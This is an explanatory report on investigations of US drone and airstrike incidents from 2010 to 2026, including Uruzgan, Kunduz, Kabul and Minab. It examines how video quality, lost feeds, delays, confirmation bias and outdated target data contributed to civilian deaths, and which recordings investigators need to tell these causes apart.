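On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying villagers in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010). A Predator drone had followed the convoy for hours, while its crew in Nevada and video analysts in Florida looked for threats to American soldiers nearby.

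CorpWatch quotes the crew's recorded conversations. Before the attack, the crew discussed a "possible rifle", then a man who appeared to be holding a weapon. They had been told to expect 21 men and no women. About 20 minutes after the attack, they could find no weapons on the people in the middle vehicle and saw what looked like three women and two children.

CorpWatch blames the video, rating the camera on the first Predators at level 5 on the video interpretability scale and saying that it takes level 8 to tell a man from a woman or child. Under the Motion Imagery Standards Board's equation, gaining three levels through resolution alone would require a ground sample distance one-eighth as large.

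According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the official investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed the Predator crew for having "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to give the ground commander accurate analysis.

Both explanations can be true. If the picture was too coarse to show who was in the vehicles, the crew should have reported that they could not tell. A sharper camera might have corrected the reports of weapons, but perhaps not the count of women. One crew member suggested afterwards that the women and children had stayed in the vehicles when the convoy stopped. If so, it would have been accurate to report that no women had been seen, but not that there were none.

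The helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that some people watching the drone's live video at first thought the explosions were from a roadside bomb the convoy had hit.

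In April 2011, during a battle in Sangin, Afghanistan, a missile from a Predator killed two Americans, Jeremy Smith and Benjamin Rast. Commanders had mistaken them for Taliban fighters based on muzzle flashes. CorpWatch reports that Smith's father later watched the video and saw only "three blobs in really dark shadows", with no recognisable uniforms or weapons.

That suggests the picture lacked detail, but it is a relative's description, not an official finding. CorpWatch does not give the military investigators' conclusions. The copy Smith's father watched may also have looked better or worse than the crew's screen. Drone operators on the US–Mexico border have a similar problem. They can see border agents but not their uniforms, so they identify the agents by asking them over the radio to wave their arms.

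### A lost feed and the wrong building: Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The official inquiry, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), counted at least 30 deaths. Government Executive's *US Blames Tech for Hospital Strike. But There’s More To The Story* (2016) gives 42.

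The gunship's crew watched the scene from on board through its sensors. The controller, a soldier who guided them by radio, was in a position more like a remote supervisor's because the controller could not see the target directly and needed video from the aircraft.

That video never arrived. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette* reports that the aircraft's satellite link broke down, which cut off video to headquarters, and that the controller's portable video receiver was not working. According to the official inquiry, a battery shortage disabled a line-of-sight device whose name is redacted, presumably that receiver. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Before the Strike, a Dire Situation* describes soldiers taking batteries from teammates' radios to keep the controllers' radios running.

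The crew that attacked the MSF hospital had the correct coordinates for their intended target, a government compound that Afghan forces planned to retake. But they had moved away to avoid a missile and were circling about 8 miles out, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack on MSF hospital a tragic but avoidable accident, Pentagon finds* (2015). From there, the coordinates pointed their sensor at an empty field 329 m from the compound. The crew looked for a large building nearby and chose the hospital. They watched it for 68 minutes before firing and saw nine people walking around, but no hostile act.

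The sensor operator almost caught the mistake. When the gunship later flew directly over the city, the same coordinates pointed the sensor at the correct compound, and the operator asked for confirmation before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator acknowledged the request but told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field. The controller then passed on a description from Afghan forces, which included an arched gate on the north side, and the crew decided that it matched the hospital.

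The controller had also referred to the building "that your sensor is on right now", which gave the crew the impression that the controller could see their video. A display could prevent this misunderstanding by showing who is receiving the feed.

The investigators found technical failures, leadership failures and violations of the rules on using force. Losing the feed removed one check, but voice radio still worked. At 02:07, one minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there neither acknowledged nor plotted them, although the hospital was on the official no-strike list.

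Stopping the attack also took far longer than any normal video delay, so saving a second on the video link would have made almost no difference. Hospital staff reached headquarters by phone at 02:19. An officer recognised 14 minutes later, at 02:33, that the gunship was hitting the hospital, and the firing ended at about 02:38.

General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, told reporters that sensors often do not show gunfire coming from a building, Government Executive reports. An operator who sees no gunfire therefore should not treat that as proof that a place is safe, or as evidence of a threat. The investigators found that the crew broke the rules by attacking without having identified a threat.

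### A child the operators missed: Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken the driver, who worked for an American aid organisation, for a bomber. For up to four or five minutes before the strike, drone operators watched the courtyard where the car stopped, according to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle*.

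Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the video showed evidence of a child two minutes before launch. A picture delay of a few seconds could not explain the failure to act on it, because two minutes is 16 times the 7.5 s that the example operator needs to see a problem, decide and send a command.

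Said concluded that the operators had missed the child, but that the child was not "100% obvious" at the time. TAG24's *Pentagon finds itself not guilty in Kabul drone strike* quotes him as saying that investigators "had the benefit of time", and The Washington Times (2021) reports his view that analysts could easily have missed the child. Misreading a clear picture therefore does not fully explain the operators' mistake.

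The official *Fact sheet investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) attributes the civilian casualties to a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence that fits an existing belief and overlook evidence against it. For example, the operators had seen a computer bag, and a bomber had carried explosives in one during an attack at the airport days earlier. A target box drawn by software could create a similar expectation.

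Replaying video can reveal details that live viewers miss. According to The Dallas Express, military analysts saw footage of civilian casualties within minutes of a strike, but only a frame-by-frame review a few hours later showed that at least three children had died.

### Outdated information: Minab

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon's investigation was almost complete by September, but no findings appear to be public as of early December 2026.

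Officials involved in that investigation described a chain of failures to reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The military still listed the site as part of a naval base. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. One analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

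The officials also blamed over-reliance on Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software. Some staff expected it to flag outdated information, although it is unclear why. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

A sharper or faster video display might not have helped, because the error was already in the target list and the evidence against it was years old. It might have helped to show when someone last checked the building's use, just as a video display should show the picture's age. That would have worked only if someone had acted on an old date.

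### Telling the causes apart

If the example aircraft attacked the marked car in human-in-the-loop mode and injured a child standing beside it, investigators would need the camera's recording, a recording of the operator's screen, timestamps, data-link logs and the operator's communications. The table shows how these records could indicate different causes.

| What the records show | Where the failure occurred |
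|---|---|
| The child is missing or unrecognisable in the camera's own recording | Sensor, viewing angle or camera direction |
| The child is clear in the camera's recording but blurred on the operator's screen | Compression, data link or screen layout |
| The child appears on the screen only after the operator approves the attack | Delay |
| The screen is blank or stuck on an old frame | Lost or frozen feed |
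| The child is clear on the screen before the approval, but nobody mentions them | Attention or interpretation |
| The operator mentions the child, but the person deciding never hears | Communication |
| The video is accurate, but the target list describes the site as it was years ago | Outdated information |

Sometimes the sensor never detects the object. US Army investigators found that radar had not picked up the Iranian drone that killed six soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 (The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, 2026). A better display of that radar's data would not have shown the drone.

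An investigation's conclusion can depend on which timestamps it uses. Suppose pictures take 1.0 s to reach the operator's screen. A child steps in front of the camera at 12:00:00.0, the operator approves the attack at 12:00:00.8, and the aircraft receives the approval at 12:00:01.3. The child appears on the screen at 12:00:01.0, 0.2 s after the operator approved the attack. But the camera's recording shows the child 1.3 s before the approval reaches the aircraft, so an investigator who didn't account for the picture delay could wrongly conclude that the operator ignored the child.

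A small clock error could hide that the operator pressed the key before the child appeared on the screen. If the control station's clock ran 0.3 s fast, its log would put the key press at 12:00:01.1, when the child was already on the screen. Logging the number of the displayed frame at each key press avoids the problem, because investigators can look up that frame.

Link logs show whether information was sent and whether it arrived. At 18:47 the evening before the Kunduz attack, headquarters emailed the gunship a file marking the hospital's location. Investigators found that the email had still not arrived when the satellite link failed at 21:09, and that headquarters never checked whether the crew had received it. Timestamps on the crew's computer showed that the email arrived at 15:26 on 4 October, the day after the attack.

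Instrument records can also contradict witnesses. The ground commander at Kunduz said that the Afghan convoy was about 600 m from its target and under fire when the commander ordered the attack. Aircraft video and tracking data showed that it was about 9 km from the target and not under fire. Investigators who visited the site confirmed that neither the commander nor the controller could have seen the target from their position.

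Recorded communications show what people thought they were seeing. At Kunduz, they revealed the sensor operator's doubts. Silence is harder to interpret, because an operator who says nothing may have missed something or seen it and thought it unimportant. Transcripts can also contain errors. The Kunduz investigators replayed garbled audio and found that the transcript had attributed a radio call to the wrong person.

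Some recordings lack the data needed for this work. CorpWatch describes a 2013 Pentagon test of a week's data from 80 surveillance aircraft. Only two out of three provided location data. Predators and Reapers with analogue video gave complete data only once every two to four seconds. The example car travels 30 to 60 m in that time, so investigators could struggle to tell exactly which stretch of road a frame showed.

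An autonomous system should also record which objects its software detected, how it labelled them and the confidence scores it assigned. Otherwise investigators could not tell whether the software failed to detect the child or detected the child but did not alert the operator.

### Why the sensor's recording can be misleading

The recording stored on the aircraft may be much better than the video the operator saw, because it can be saved before heavy compression and has no frames damaged or lost on the link. Reviewers can enlarge it on a good screen, pause it and replay it. They also know that somebody died and where to look. A child they find easily may have appeared to the operator as a few blurred pixels in a small window, visible for a second while the operator was looking at something else.

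To judge whether the operator should have noticed the child, investigators can show the recording of the operator's screen to trained operators who know nothing about the case. These viewers should watch it once, at normal speed and in the original window size, mixed with clips that contain no child. If 18 out of 20 notice the child, the picture was probably good enough. If only two do, the display or the task is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness. The test may still overestimate what the original operator could have noticed, because the viewers are rested and do not already believe the car belongs to a bomber.

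A screen recording does not capture glare, a dimmed monitor or how far the operator sat from the screen. Investigators therefore also need the monitor's settings and, if possible, a chance to replay the recording at the original workstation.

The buyer should require the system to keep both the on-board recording and the control station's recording. If a drone destroys itself when it attacks, its on-board recording is lost unless it has already sent a copy. The control station's recording then shows what the operator saw, but if a generative codec produced the picture, that recording cannot prove what was in front of the camera.
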